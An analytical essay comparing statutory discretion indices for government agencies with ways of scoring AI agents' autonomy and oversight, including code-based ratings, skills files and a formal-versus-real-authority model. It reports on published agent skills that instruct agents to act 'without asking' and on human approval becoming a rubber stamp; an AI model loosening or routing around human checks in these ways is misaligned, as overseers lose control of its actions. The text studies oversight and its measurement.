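Epstein and O'Halloran compare Congress to a company deciding whether to make a part or buy it from a supplier. Writing a detailed law takes time and expertise, and committees tend to fill it with favors for their members' districts. Leaving the details to an agency avoids these problems but risks policies that Congress dislikes. They cite airline safety as a case where delegation is attractive, because legislators get no credit for safe flights but could be blamed for a crash.

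If legislators weigh the drawbacks in this way, Congress should give the executive less discretion when the other party holds the presidency. It should give more when the committee that handles a subject has different preferences from the rest of Congress, or when the subject is complicated.

Epstein and O'Halloran tested these predictions with multiple regression, which estimates how discretion changes with one factor while holding the others in the model constant. They ran six versions with different combinations of measures.

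| Factor | How they measured it | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Divided government | 1 if one party doesn't control both chambers and the presidency, otherwise 0 | −0.04 |
| Opposition's lead in seats | Average lead in the two chambers (0.10 if the opposition has 55% and the president's party 45%) | −0.17 to −0.18 |
| Committee out of step | Gap between the typical majority-party member of the committee and of the whole party, on a liberal–conservative scale | 0.27 to 0.39 |
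| Complexity: all hearings | Average number held by the committee | 0.001 |
| Complexity: oversight hearings | Average number held by the committee | 0.01 |
| Complexity: scope | Number of agencies and subjects the committee covers | 0.01 |

All of these are statistically significant and have the predicted sign. Divided government lowers the discretion score by 0.04, which is about a fifth of the average score of 0.18. The coefficients in the table aren't directly comparable, because the factors have different units. A difference of one standard deviation in divided government, the committee measure or the number of hearings goes with a change of about 0.02 in the score. Epstein and O'Halloran likewise report that the three kinds of factor have roughly equal effects.

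The Agriculture Committee fits the second prediction well. Its members represent farm interests much more heavily than Congress as a whole does, and the laws it produces give the executive a good deal of discretion. Epstein and O'Halloran interpret this to mean that the rest of Congress would rather leave farm policy to an agency than let the committee trade favors over it.

These results also give some support to the index itself. If the scores were mostly noise from arbitrary weights and uneven summaries, they probably wouldn't match three separate predictions. But the support is limited because the theory behind those predictions is itself being tested with the same scores. An index that measured something close to discretion, such as how technical a law is, might produce a similar pattern for hearings and scope.

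The regressions also warrant caution for statistical reasons. They have 292 observations from a sample of 257 laws, because a law that went through several committees appears more than once. Repeating a law makes the estimates look more precise than they are. The models also include no measure of time. Discretion was high during unified government under Kennedy and Johnson and low during divided government under Reagan and George H. W. Bush, so some of the apparent effect of divided government could come from whatever else changed between the 1960s and the 1980s.

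Some presidencies did not fit the pattern. Laws passed in Nixon's first two years gave the executive more discretion than expected given the opposition's strength in Congress. Carter got less than expected in all four years, even though his own party controlled both chambers.

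## Later discretion measures and why their scores differ

Political scientists have adapted Epstein and O'Halloran's index many times since 1999, and there is no longer a single "discretion index". The versions differ in which documents they use, how they count constraints and what they divide by. These differences can move the same law from one end of the scale to the other.

### Counting pages

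In their 2002 book *Deliberate Discretion?*, John Huber and Charles Shipan used the length of a statute as an inverse measure of discretion. They reasoned that the longer of two laws on the same topic probably contains more instructions to the agency and so leaves it less leeway. The laws must share a topic because a tax code will be longer than a law creating a holiday, however much legislators trust the officials involved. Huber and Shipan applied the measure to changes in American states' laws on Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes.

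Page counts need almost no judgment from coders, but Bolton and Thrower (2015) object in *The Constraining Power of the Purse* that a longer law may also grant more powers. Their measure divides the new money Congress gives an agency each year by the number of pages about that agency in the appropriations committee's report. These reports aren't law, but agencies usually follow them because the same committee will consider their budget next year. Between 1980 and 2013, a typical agency got about $134 million per page. Agencies with 1 percent more money had reports about 0.4 percent longer, so the agencies with the most money would tend to rank as the least free if measured by page count alone.

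Since Congress passes appropriations every year, this measure can show an agency losing discretion as well as gaining it. Agencies got about 16 to 24 percent less money per page from a chamber that the president's opponents controlled, which fits Epstein and O'Halloran's finding on divided government. Money is only a rough proxy for discretion, though. An agency with a single page of instructions to buy a particular $2 billion telescope would score far above average even though it had almost nothing to decide.

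Bolton and Thrower also show how much a score depends on which documents are coded. The 1961 Inter-American appropriation limits the interest rates on loans made with the money, but the fourteen types of constraint on the coders' list are mostly procedural, so this limit doesn't count. The law therefore gets the top score of 1 on Epstein and O'Halloran's index, which implies that it has no constraints. In its report on the same law, a Senate committee asked for semiannual reports on the loans. Reporting is on the list, but the coders didn't use committee reports.

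### Twelve constraints for the European Union

Fabio Franchino adapted the index to European Union (EU) law in work published in 2004 and 2007. The principal is the Council of the EU, which is made up of ministers from the member states and now usually legislates with the European Parliament. The two main delegates are the European Commission, the EU's executive, and the national authorities of the member states. Franchino scored the delegates separately because a law can leave one of them far more discretion than the other.

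Franchino's list has twelve types of constraint. Ten come from the American list of fourteen, leaving out appointment limits, compensations, direct oversight and the legislative veto. The other two cover cases where a legislative or executive body may intervene but doesn't have to.

In a draft of *Measuring Delegation and Discretion in Democratic Political Institutions with Artificial Intelligence*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2024) use only seven categories, which they attribute to Epstein and O'Halloran. If a law's only constraints are time limits and spending limits, its constraint ratio is 2/14, or 0.14, on the American list, 0.17 on Franchino's, and 0.29 on the list of seven.

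### Types or uses

All these lists record whether a type of constraint appears in a law, but not how often. *Concepts and measures of bureaucratic constraints in European Union laws* (Franchino, Migliorati and colleagues, 2023) questions that choice with an early regulation on freight charges. The Commission could postpone a deadline for carriers to attach transport documents to their goods, but had to consult the Council first. It could also penalize carriers that discriminated by country, but had to consult the member states concerned first. These two consultation requirements apply to different powers but count as one type. Without the second requirement, the Commission would have been freer to impose penalties, but its discretion score would have been the same.

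Franchino and colleagues therefore compare two ratios:

constraint variation ratio = types of constraint present / 12

constraint frequency ratio = uses of any constraint / major provisions

The variation ratio treats constraints as a fixed set of tools, each of which applies to the whole law once legislators use it, whereas the frequency ratio treats them as conditions that legislators can attach to particular provisions as often as they like.

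The researchers calculated both ratios for two sets of major EU laws, 158 from 1958 to 1993 and 276 from 1985 to 2016. The correlation between the two ratios was 0.70 for constraints on the Commission and 0.44 for constraints on national authorities. One ratio therefore accounts for about half of the variation in the other for the Commission, but only about a fifth for national authorities (the squared correlations). The correlations were weaker in the newer set, at 0.57 and 0.38.

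Even these figures may overstate the agreement. The two ratios were equal in 41 percent of laws for the Commission and 16 percent for national authorities. Many of these laws probably place no constraints on the delegate in question, because fractions with such different denominators are rarely equal unless both are zero.

Three cases show how far apart the ratios can be:

| Law | Constraints | Variation ratio | Frequency ratio |
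|---|---|---|---|
| Directives on nurses and midwives | Many detailed rules, all of one type | 0.08 | 0.36 to 0.38 |
| Regulation creating an infrastructure fund | Seven types, each used about once | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Directive 2013/36, on banks | Seven types, used 22 times in 551 provisions | 0.58 | 0.04 |

The directives on nurses and midwives specify, for example, the minimum years of schooling and hours of training that a qualification needs for other member states to recognize it. National authorities had little room to depart from these rules, but every one of these rules counts as a rulemaking requirement. The banking directive has the highest variation ratio in the data but a below-average frequency ratio.

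Suppose that half the provisions in each of these directives delegate something to national authorities. With the variation ratio, Epstein and O'Halloran's formula gives the nursing directives a discretion score of 0.5 × (1 − 0.08), or 0.46, and the banking directive 0.21. With the frequency ratio, the nursing directives score about 0.32 and the banking directive 0.48, so the choice of ratio reverses which law is scored as leaving national authorities more freedom.

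### Why long laws separate the ratios

The variation ratio always divides the number of constraint types in a law by 12, while the frequency ratio divides the number of constraints by the number of provisions. If five laws each have 20 provisions and four constraints of three different types, each law has a variation ratio of 3/12, or 0.25, and a frequency ratio of 4/20, or 0.20. If the legislature passes all five as a single law, with 100 provisions and 20 constraints, the frequency ratio is still 0.20. But if the five laws used seven different types between them, the variation ratio rises to 7/12, or 0.58, even though every power is subject to the same conditions as before.

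Real laws show the same pattern. Franchino and colleagues subtracted the frequency ratio from the variation ratio and found that the difference correlated with the number of provisions, at 0.59 for the Commission and 0.66 for national authorities. This strengthens the suspicion that longer laws explain part of the rise in constraint types in the American data.

Franchino and colleagues prefer the frequency ratio, and they have a good case for repeated constraints. The ratio works less well for a constraint that covers a whole law. If a law with 100 provisions expires after five years, the expiry clause ends every power in it but adds only 0.01 to the frequency ratio. They describe a possible compromise, taken from other research on the Commission, that separates constraints on a whole act from constraints on particular powers. A 2014 regulation on development aid, for example, expired in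 2020, and the Council and Parliament could also revoke the Commission's power to adopt further rules in four specific areas. Recording the expiry date once is enough, but it matters whether the power to revoke covers four areas or two.

The frequency ratio also counts provisions that delegate nothing. The banking directive has a low ratio, with 22 constraints in 551 provisions, but those constraints could still be tight if they all applied to a few important powers. Dividing the number of constraints by the number of delegating provisions would partly correct for this. Matching each constraint to the powers it limits would be better but would take much more work.

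### Thirteen values

The half of Epstein and O'Halloran's index that measures constraints moves in large steps, although they described the index as continuous. With twelve types of constraint, the variation ratio can take only 13 values, from 0/12 to 12/12. Only eight of these occur in the EU data, because no law has more than seven types. The final scores look finer because the delegation ratio can take many more values. But the scores of two laws with the same delegation ratio can differ only by whole steps, as autonomy levels do. If both laws delegate in 30 percent of their provisions, each step is 0.3/12, or 0.025.

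According to Franchino and colleagues, the frequency ratio can take one more value than the law has major provisions, and 92 percent of the laws they studied have more than 12 such provisions. The number of possible values affects how much a coding mistake changes the score. A coder who wrongly identifies a new type of constraint raises the variation ratio by 0.08, whatever the law's length. One wrongly counted use in a law with 100 provisions raises the frequency ratio by only 0.01. But a coder who overlooks the second of two time limits changes the frequency ratio and leaves the variation ratio correct.

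### Weighted versions

Both ratios give every type of constraint the same weight. In *Joint bodies in the European Union's international agreements*, Gastinger and Dür (2021) instead weight the five indicators in their index of the Commission's discretion by how often each appears in the index, as Franchino and colleagues explain. Gastinger and Dür studied nearly 300 committees in which EU and foreign officials carry out international agreements, and found that the complexity of an agreement, the voting rule and conflict within the Council all helped explain how much discretion the Commission had.

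With such a rule, researchers don't have to pick the weights by hand, but a common restriction isn't necessarily a strong one. In Epstein and O'Halloran's sample, for example, reporting requirements are far more common than requirements for congressional approval. Franchino and colleagues find weights appealing in principle but hard to apply. They also conclude that wrong weights would distort both ratios about equally, so the problem is no reason to prefer one over the other.

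### Coding laws by machine

Hand coding is slow, so most of these datasets cover only a few hundred major laws. Anastasopoulos and Bertelli (2019), in *Understanding Delegation Through Machine Learning*, trained software on Franchino's hand-coded provisions and applied it to all EU directives and regulations from 1958 to 2017. The software builds many small decision trees, which sort provisions by the words and two-word phrases in them, and combines the results into a probability that a provision delegates. Provisions above 50 percent count as delegating. Separate classifiers do the same for each type of constraint.

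The project's *Supplementary Materials for Understanding delegation through machine learning* show how much the measured share of delegating provisions depends on how laws are divided. The researchers split Franchino's 158 laws into 8,417 provisions, a finer division than Franchino had used. Of these, 15.4 percent delegated to member states, a lower share than in the original coding because the total number of provisions was larger.

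Accuracy, the share of provisions that the software classifies correctly, is a poor test here. Only 6.3 percent of the provisions delegate to the Commission, so a program that never found any delegation would be right about 94 percent of the time. Researchers therefore also use precision, the share of flagged provisions that really do delegate, and recall, the share of delegating provisions that the software finds. The F1 score combines them:

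F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The classifiers for delegation did fairly well, with F1 scores of 0.75 for the Commission and 0.73 for member states. Constraints were much harder to classify. Franchino and colleagues judged that only five of the 16 constraint classifiers performed well (an F1 above 0.5), while three were middling and eight were poor. The software confused constraints with similar wording, such as cases where another body must act and cases where it may. It also had few examples of some types to learn from. The member-state data, for example, contained just one provision requiring a public hearing.

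Anastasopoulos and Bertelli trained no classifier for the rarest types. They had eight classifiers for member states but still divided by 12, so even a law with all 12 types would get a variation ratio of at most 0.67.

The variation ratio is also less reliable for long laws, because a single false alarm is enough to mark a type as present. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of provisions, independently of one another. In a law with 551 provisions, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^551, or more than 99 percent. The variation ratio would nearly always include that type, whether or not the law did, while the frequency ratio would rise by only about 0.01.

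Franchino and colleagues tried measuring discretion by grammar instead of word counts. In one rule of a 1962 EU competition regulation, the Commission decides after consulting a national authority. In another, member states act after consulting the Commission. The words are almost the same, but the first rule constrains the Commission and the second the member states. Software that identifies the subject and verb of each sentence can tell the two rules apart. The team's software classifies "the Commission shall inform" as a constraint and "the Commission shall require" as a power.

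On the newer set of 276 laws, the number of constraints this method found correlated with hand coding at 0.47 for the Commission and 0.64 for national authorities. The correlations for Anastasopoulos and Bertelli's classifiers were 0.30 and 0.47. Neither method matches hand coding closely enough to replace a human coder for a single law. In *Identifying delegation and constraints in legislative texts*, Franchino, Migliorati and colleagues (2026) have since applied grammatical rules to more than 600,000 sentences from 9,319 EU laws. They report that the rules perform very well against human coding and better than transformer models, the type of neural network behind modern language models.

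### Language models as coders

Anastasopoulos and Lian tested several language models on a random sample of 5,000 provisions from the same EU data. The models' only task was to classify whether each provision delegates.

| Model | Accuracy | Precision on delegation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, shown similar examples | 0.84 | 0.29 |
| BERT, a smaller model, in a version trained on legal texts | 0.76 | 0.34 |
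| Llama 3.2 3B, best precision of several set-ups | 0.78 | 0.33 |

About seven in ten of the provisions GPT-4o flagged as delegating did not delegate. Its accuracy can still look respectable because at most 22 percent of provisions in the full dataset delegate to either the Commission or the member states, so answering "no" every time would be about 78 percent accurate or more. The draft also reports an F1 of 0.91 for GPT-4o, which can't describe its performance on delegation alone, since a precision of 0.29 limits the F1 to 0.45 even with perfect recall.

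The older decision trees seem to have done better. Their F1 of 0.73 requires precision of at least about 0.57, roughly twice GPT-4o's. However, the samples and tasks differed, and the prompts printed in the draft wrongly describe the provisions as coming from bills in Congress, which probably lowered GPT-4o's score. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its score is weak evidence about the models available in late 2026. In the published version of the study, in *Delegation Across Democracies*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2025) instead examined landmark American laws and reported high accuracy for LegalBERT, a BERT model trained on legal texts.

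Scores were higher on a simpler task. In *Introduction to the Nondelegation Project (Beta), Version 1.0*, McLaughlin and Scacchi (2025) had language models sort sections of American law into specific grants of authority, which direct an agency to do a particular regulatory task, and general ones, which are broad or vague. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash each agreed with the human classification 94 percent of the time, and Claude 3 Opus 91 percent. The paper's publisher, the Pacific Legal Foundation, is an advocacy group that wants tighter limits on delegation.

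The test used only 18 statutes, so 94 percent presumably means 17 out of 18. That result is compatible with a true accuracy from about 73 percent to nearly 100 percent. No whole number of correct answers out of 18 comes to 91 percent, so some of the figures may average several runs. The two categories also leave out most of what a discretion index measures. A broad power to make rules counts as "general" whether the agency can use it freely or must hold hearings, consult the states and stop after two years.

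## Autonomy scores coded from agents' software and configurations

Like a law that delegates power, an AI agent's software sets out the agent's powers in advance. It fixes which tools the agent can use, where it can use them and when it has to stop for a human. Much of this is visible in the source code, and researchers have begun to score it in roughly the way political scientists score statutes.

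Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, developed the method furthest. They inspect orchestration code, the software that passes a language model's output to tools, users and other agents. They built their ratings around AutoGen, a popular open-source framework for making agents. Inspecting the code doesn't require running the agent, so it is cheap, can't cause harm and can happen before release. But it misses anything that emerges only in use, such as how an agent adapts to a user's replies.

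### Five attributes

Cihon and colleagues divide autonomy into impact, which is what the system can do, and oversight, which is how developers and users monitor and direct it. Impact has two attributes and oversight has three. A higher rating on any attribute means more autonomy.

| Attribute | Lower | Middle | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions (impact) | Conversation only | Preset tools for specific actions | Can run code, and so take almost any action |
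| Environment (impact) | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | A container that keeps the agent from directly changing the machine it runs on | Access to both the internet and the machine |
| Orchestration (oversight) | Developer fixes the flow of interactions in advance | Flexible flow with a limited number of rounds | No limit |
| Human in the loop (oversight) | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user |
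| Observability (oversight) | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

The human-in-the-loop rating depends on a parameter that can be "always", "terminate" or "never". The orchestration rating depends on whether the developer has capped the number of rounds. For actions, the rater looks for a line that switches code execution off, and gives the highest rating if the line is missing.

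These rules are concrete, but they give the same rating to some arrangements that differ in authority. An agent set to "always" asks for human input after every step and gets the lowest rating. It normally waits for that input, but a developer can add an automatic reply that lets it continue after a delay, and the rating stays the same. Waiting for input resembles level 5 on Sheridan's scale, where nothing happens without approval, while the automatic reply is closer to the timed veto at level 6.

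### Ten applications and three raters

Three researchers scored ten applications built on AutoGen and then settled on consensus ratings. The last column gives Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

| Attribute | Lower | Middle | Higher | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0.30 |
| Environment | 1 | 2 | 7 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0.65 |
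| Observability | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.47 |

Kappa across all the ratings was 0.64, which researchers usually call substantial agreement. There is less evidence of agreement for the level schemes for AI agents, since their proposers mostly haven't tested it. But ten applications is a very small sample.

Cihon and colleagues say the figure for actions is low because AutoGen's own settings show only some of what an agent can do. Developers also write custom tools and add other frameworks, and a rater has to find these and work out what they allow.

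Actions may have a lower kappa than orchestration (0.30 against 0.67) partly because eight of the ten applications got the same rating for actions, which made chance agreement high. If the raters' individual scores were spread like the consensus scores, two raters would agree by chance on 68 percent of the applications for actions, but on only 38 percent for orchestration. The kappas would then correspond to actual agreement of about 78 percent for actions and 80 percent for orchestration, so the raters may have disagreed about actions no more often than about orchestration. The low kappa would still be a problem, because it would mean that the rating hardly distinguishes one application from another, and actions are the attribute closest to a delegated power.

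The same effect makes agreement look better in the overall kappa than in the five separate kappas, which average 0.54. Pooling ratings with different distributions lowers the agreement expected by chance, which raises kappa.

Other attributes were also difficult to rate. Logs may help a developer find bugs without giving a user any information, so the lower and middle ratings for observability were hard to separate. An agent in a restricted environment might still reach other systems through their programming interfaces.

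Mixed systems are another difficulty. GraphRAG, an application for reasoning over data, and Dream Team, a software development application, each have one sub-agent that involves a human and others that don't. The scoring guide puts mixed systems in the middle category, but the consensus ratings put GraphRAG in the lower one and Dream Team in the higher one. There may be a good reason for these ratings, such as how much work the human-facing sub-agent does, but the guide doesn't give one.

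The pilot also found that developers mostly kept AutoGen's default settings. One exception was Composio, which consistently overrode the default so that agents ran code outside the protective container. The people who choose a framework's defaults therefore largely determine how much authority the agents built on it have, probably without knowing what most of those agents will do.

### Adding the ratings up

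Cihon and colleagues don't combine their five ratings. The obvious way would be to score lower, middle and higher as 0, 1 and 2, and add them to get a total from 0 to 10. This would require three assumptions:

- The step from lower to middle is as large as the step from middle to higher.
- A step on one attribute is worth a step on any other, so keeping no logs adds as much autonomy as gaining the power to run any code.
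- A low rating on one attribute can offset a high rating on another.

The published ratings show the problem with adding up the scores. Composio and GPT-Academic can both run arbitrary code with unrestricted access, but Composio never consults its user, while GPT-Academic always does. GPT-Academic would still total 7 and Composio only 6, because Composio has a fixed flow and better displays for users.

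The third assumption fails most clearly when an agent has no powers. Two chatbots talking to each other on an unprotected computer, with no tools, no limit on rounds, no human input and no logs, would score a total of 8. That is higher than Composio's total, although the chatbots could only talk.

Multiplying everything else by the actions rating would avoid this. The two chatbots would then score 0, just as a law that delegates nothing does on the discretion index. Cihon and colleagues describe impact as an "interplay" between actions and environment, which suggests that an open environment matters only if the agent can act in it. But someone would still have to choose the weights.

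### Impact and oversight beside delegation and constraint

A rater inspecting an agent's code looks for powers and limits on them, much as someone coding a statute does. Most of the five attributes have a rough counterpart in Epstein and O'Halloran's coding.

| Feature of the software | Nearest counterpart in a statute |
|---|---|
| Tools and code execution | Provisions that give the agency something to decide |
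| Limits on internet access, memory or computing power | Spending limits and exemptions |
| Fixed flow of interactions | Rulemaking requirements |
| Cap on rounds | Time limits |
| Human input | Consultation, or approval by Congress or the president |
| Dashboards and logs | Reporting requirements and direct oversight |

Autonomy scores and discretion indices separate powers from constraints differently. A limited environment lowers an agent's impact rating, whereas a spending limit in a statute counts as a constraint. This difference matters little if the ratings stay separate, but it would matter in any formula that treats powers and constraints differently.

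An American agency has no power by default and gets it only from law, whereas an AutoGen application gets the highest rating for actions by default, unless its code turns execution off. Anyone scoring an agent must therefore know the framework's defaults as well as the application's own code. A change in a default could give an application more authority even if nobody edits the application's code.

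A container has no real counterpart in a statute because it physically prevents an action, whereas an agency can ignore a duty to consult and a court may have to undo the decision afterwards. It is also hard to find a counterpart for creating sub-agents. AutoGen's AutoBuild feature can let a system create an unlimited number of them to finish a task, while an agency that wants more staff needs a budget.

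Unlike the discretion indices, the software ratings do not cover appeals, public hearings or compensation. These protect people affected by a decision, whereas a dashboard for the user does not help a customer whose refund the agent has refused. The ratings also lack a denominator like the delegation ratio's, because source code does not list the decisions the principal has kept.

Cihon and colleagues measure the authority that an agent's software grants it. A company's own rules can be stricter. For example, a company could forbid its staff to use an agent for payments even though the agent has the tools to make them.

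*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) applies the impact half of this approach to 177,436 published agent tools. Software sorted the tools by whether they read data, analyze it or change something, and by whether they work in a narrow or an open environment. For example, a tool that can only send cryptocurrency is a narrow action tool, while one that controls a computer with mouse clicks is a general action tool. Stein also estimated the stakes, which can't be determined from AutoGen's settings, by looking at how consequential decisions are in the occupations a tool supports. But Stein treats autonomy as a matter of how someone configures the agent, so these codes cover what a tool can do and not whether a person must approve its actions.

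### Coding written instructions

Many agents also follow instructions in ordinary language. A skill is a reusable file of such instructions, which an agent loads when a task matches the file's description. Skills resemble statutes more than source code does, because they state what the agent should do without necessarily enforcing it.

In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, Sanko and Tian (2026) study 1.53 million English-language skills from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They split the text into sentences, bullet points, table cells and lines of code, and use a list of phrases such as "without asking" to pick out 1.37 million candidates. A coder then decides whether a candidate instructs the agent about human oversight and, if so, whether it loosens or tightens it. The test is whether deleting the candidate would change how much control a human has.

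Whether a phrase loosens or tightens oversight depends on its context. For example, "Push without confirmation" in a list of steps tells the agent to push without asking, but under the heading "Never" it requires the agent to ask first.

In the hand-coded sample, weighted to represent the candidates, 36.4 percent of lines tightened oversight and 13.3 percent loosened it. About 70 percent of the loosening instructions were unconditional. A researcher and a language model coded 400 lines with a kappa of 0.82, which isn't evidence that two people would agree as well.

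These percentages cover only lines that contained a suspicious phrase. Sanko and Tian estimate that 5.8 percent of skills contain a loosening instruction and 16.9 percent contain a tightening one. In a check, the phrase list matched only about a third of loosening instructions and a sixth of tightening ones, so both estimates are probably too low.

The fourteen types of constraint on Epstein and O'Halloran's list can only reduce an agency's discretion. But a skill can remove checks on an agent as well as add them, so an index for agents would need to subtract some instructions from the count of constraints. It would also need to count powers, which Sanko and Tian don't do.

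### No discretion index for agents yet

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a statutory discretion index applied to AI agents. The nearest work supplies pieces of one.

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, uses administrative law to consider which AI governance decisions people could delegate to AI systems. Caputo cites Epstein and O'Halloran and recommends limited purposes, required reasons and public participation, but computes no score. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) formally defines a "delegation envelope", the set of actions that an agent may take without asking. A company could use the definition to determine whether a payment is inside the envelope, but not whether one envelope is larger than another.

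Staufer and colleagues' AI Agent Index comes closer to a list of constraints. It records autonomy levels, approval rules, monitoring and emergency stops as separate entries instead of combining them into a score. Twenty of the 30 products had a documented way to pause or stop the agent, and four lacked one despite running autonomously.

*Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026) includes a document that sets out the authority of an agent coordinating patients' discharge from a hospital. The agent may read charts and compare medication lists by itself, and may draft discharge instructions for a clinician. It may not sign discharge orders or change standing medication orders, and it must stop if missing chart data remains unresolved for two hours. A political scientist would have little trouble coding a document like this, because it contains recognizable powers and constraints, including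 a kind of time limit.

Documents this explicit seem to be rare. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) reports explicit permissions in only 31 of 6,145 configuration files for AI agents, or 0.5 percent. The share was 33.4 percent for workflow files on GitHub Actions, a service that runs programmers' routine jobs automatically. The search matched text patterns, so it would have missed permissions written in ordinary prose, and some users may keep their permissions in private settings. Even so, an index based only on formal permissions would have very little data.

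### Published skills as a record of adoption

Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026), in *Who Delegates to AI?*, used the same collection of skills to study which occupations' work people have built into agents. They argue that a published skill is better evidence of delegation than a chatbot conversation, because someone has defined a procedure in advance.

The collection held 3.8 million skill files from about 282,000 public repositories as of July 2026. After dropping duplicates, very short descriptions, other languages and files unrelated to work, Lee and colleagues had 887,568 skills. They compared each skill's short description with 17,951 task statements from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in different occupations. A language model turned every text into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, and cosine similarity measured how close two texts were, with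 1 for the same direction and 0 for no relation. The Agentic Adoption Index then takes two averages:

task score = average similarity between the task and every skill

occupation's index = average of its task scores, weighted by the tasks' importance

The scores for 748 occupations range from 0.041 for oral surgeons to 0.191 for computer programmers. Management analysts rank third highest, while roofers and dental hygienists score near the bottom.

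Better-paid occupations generally have higher scores, but among those that require a master's degree or more, the score falls as wages rise. Lee and colleagues suggest that this work may be hard to specify in advance, or that professionals may choose not to hand it over, but they can't tell which from their data.

The index averages a task's similarity to every skill, which gives the same result as comparing the task with the average of all the skills. A high score therefore means that an occupation's tasks resemble the typical published skill, not that many skills exist for them. If developers published a thousand new skills that matched one dental task perfectly, the task's score would rise by only about 0.001.

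The index had a rank correlation of 0.56 with an estimate of which work AI could learn to do, but only 0.26 with how much people in different occupations use the AI model Claude. This is surprising, since one would expect a measure of adoption to correlate more strongly with use. Lee and colleagues attribute this to people building agents only where the technology is dependable, because building one takes effort. Another possibility is that the index mostly picks up work described in the language of documents, data and software, whether or not anyone has delegated that work to an agent.

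Even if the index works as intended, it measures adoption, not authority. The researchers matched only each skill's description, not the instructions below it. A skill for processing refunds would get the same score whether it required approval for every payment or had the agent pay without asking.

### Work that people could delegate

Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *The Delegation Divide*, ask how much work people could hand to agents with the technology publicly available in October 2026. Two Claude models graded all 18,796 O\*NET task statements. A task in which an agent has no meaningful role gets zero, and there are three grades above that:

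1. In augmentation, a person does the task with the AI's help at each step.
2. In partial delegation, the agent completes substantial steps by itself, but a person still has to do at least one essential step or check the work.
3. In full delegation, the agent completes the task, and a person only assigns it and accepts the result.

The models also flag four barriers, and a task can have more than one. A task has a physical barrier if it requires being present or handling objects, and an accountability barrier if law, licensing or liability requires a human to do or sign the work. It has a trust barrier if it depends on personal trust, care or persuasion, and an access barrier if it requires systems, data or places that an agent normally couldn't reach.

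The instructions tell the models to grade what is technically feasible, regardless of what the law allows. A legal duty to sign should therefore be flagged without lowering the grade, whereas a constraint in a statute lowers the discretion index. Separating feasibility from law is useful because a legislature could remove a licensing rule without changing the technology. But the two aren't fully separated in Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño's own example, where a radiologist's duty to read the images and sign the report keeps the task below full delegation.

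To get a world figure, they weighted tasks by importance and frequency, and occupations by employment in 146 countries. Partial or full delegation was possible for 35.2 percent of the work, and full delegation for 2.5 percent. They call these shares of "task time", which is a little misleading because the weights don't measure hours, and the larger figure counts the whole of a task even if a person must still do half of it. They estimate that agents could take over 29.5 percent of working time.

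The barriers help explain the pattern. Physical barriers affect 94 percent of the task weight in elementary occupations, such as cleaning and laboring. Accountability affects 45 percent of professionals' work but only 11 percent of clerical work, and clerical jobs have the largest share of fully delegable tasks. Payroll clerks reach the maximum score because all their tasks are at least partly delegable. They would score the same even if no employer had ever used an agent for payroll, because the index measures work that people could delegate, not authority they have granted.

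As a ranking of occupations, the index adds little to older measures of which jobs AI could speed up. Its correlation with one of them is 0.93, and Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño had said before collecting the main data that a correlation above 0.80 would mean the ranking added little.

The 35.2 percent also depends heavily on which model rates the tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 alone gives 35.3 percent, and Claude Haiku 5.5 alone gives 51.4 percent. The published figure is close to Sonnet's because the researchers used the lower grade whenever the models disagreed. Weighted kappa between the models was 0.77, but this measure is lenient about one-grade disagreements, and a disagreement between augmentation and partial delegation is enough to move a task in or out of the 35.2 percent.

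Human raters agreed with the models' combined grades at a weighted kappa of 0.85 on 300 tasks, although one of the paper's authors led the human rating. The human raters were more generous, judging that agents could complete 50 of the tasks in full. The models graded 42 of those as partial delegation, so the main disagreement was over whether someone needs to check the result.

Even the role that the instructions gave the model affected its ratings. On a sample of 1,500 tasks, Sonnet rated 37.6 percent as at least partly delegable when it was described as an expert rater and 56.8 percent when it was described as a coding agent with tools.

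## Authority granted and authority exercised

Autonomy levels are based on an agent's design and discretion indices on a law's text, so neither score depends on what people do once the delegate starts work. Suppose the invoice agent prepares 400 payments a day, and the clerk clicks "approve" on every one without reading it. The agent stays at level 5 on Sheridan's scale because a human still has to approve each payment, but in practice the agent decides who gets paid.

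### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. The clerk has formal authority over the payments, but the agent has nearly all the real authority. The paper describes the same split throughout large companies. For example, shareholders have limited control over the board, and top executives often approve whatever projects the divisions propose.

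In their model, a principal and a subordinate choose among several projects that look alike until someone investigates them. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. A principal who has formal authority and knows the projects picks the best one for itself. A principal who has learned nothing accepts the subordinate's proposal, because another project chosen blindly could be much worse. The subordinate therefore has real authority only if it is informed and the principal isn't:

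chance that the subordinate has real authority = (1 − E) × e

Suppose the agent has the information it needs for 95 percent of invoices. If the clerk investigates 90 percent of them, the agent has real authority over about 10 percent of the payments (0.1 × 0.95), compared with about 86 percent (0.9 × 0.95) if the clerk investigates only 10 percent. The clerk's formal authority and the agent's autonomy level are the same in both cases.

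Approving without checking isn't necessarily careless. Let B be the value to the principal of its own best choice, and let α, a number between 0 and 1, measure how well the subordinate's favorite project serves the principal. Then, before subtracting the cost of investigating:

principal's expected benefit = E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

If e and α are both 0.95, a clerk who never looks still gets about 90 percent of B without the work of looking. But α may be lower than the clerk thinks, and a clerk who never looks is unlikely to find out.

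Aghion and Tirole list several conditions that shift real authority to the subordinate, including urgent decisions and a principal overloaded with decisions. They observe that outside members of a thesis jury usually have to accept the thesis if they only get involved once it arrives. Overload seems especially relevant to AI agents, which can request approval much faster than a person can read the requests.

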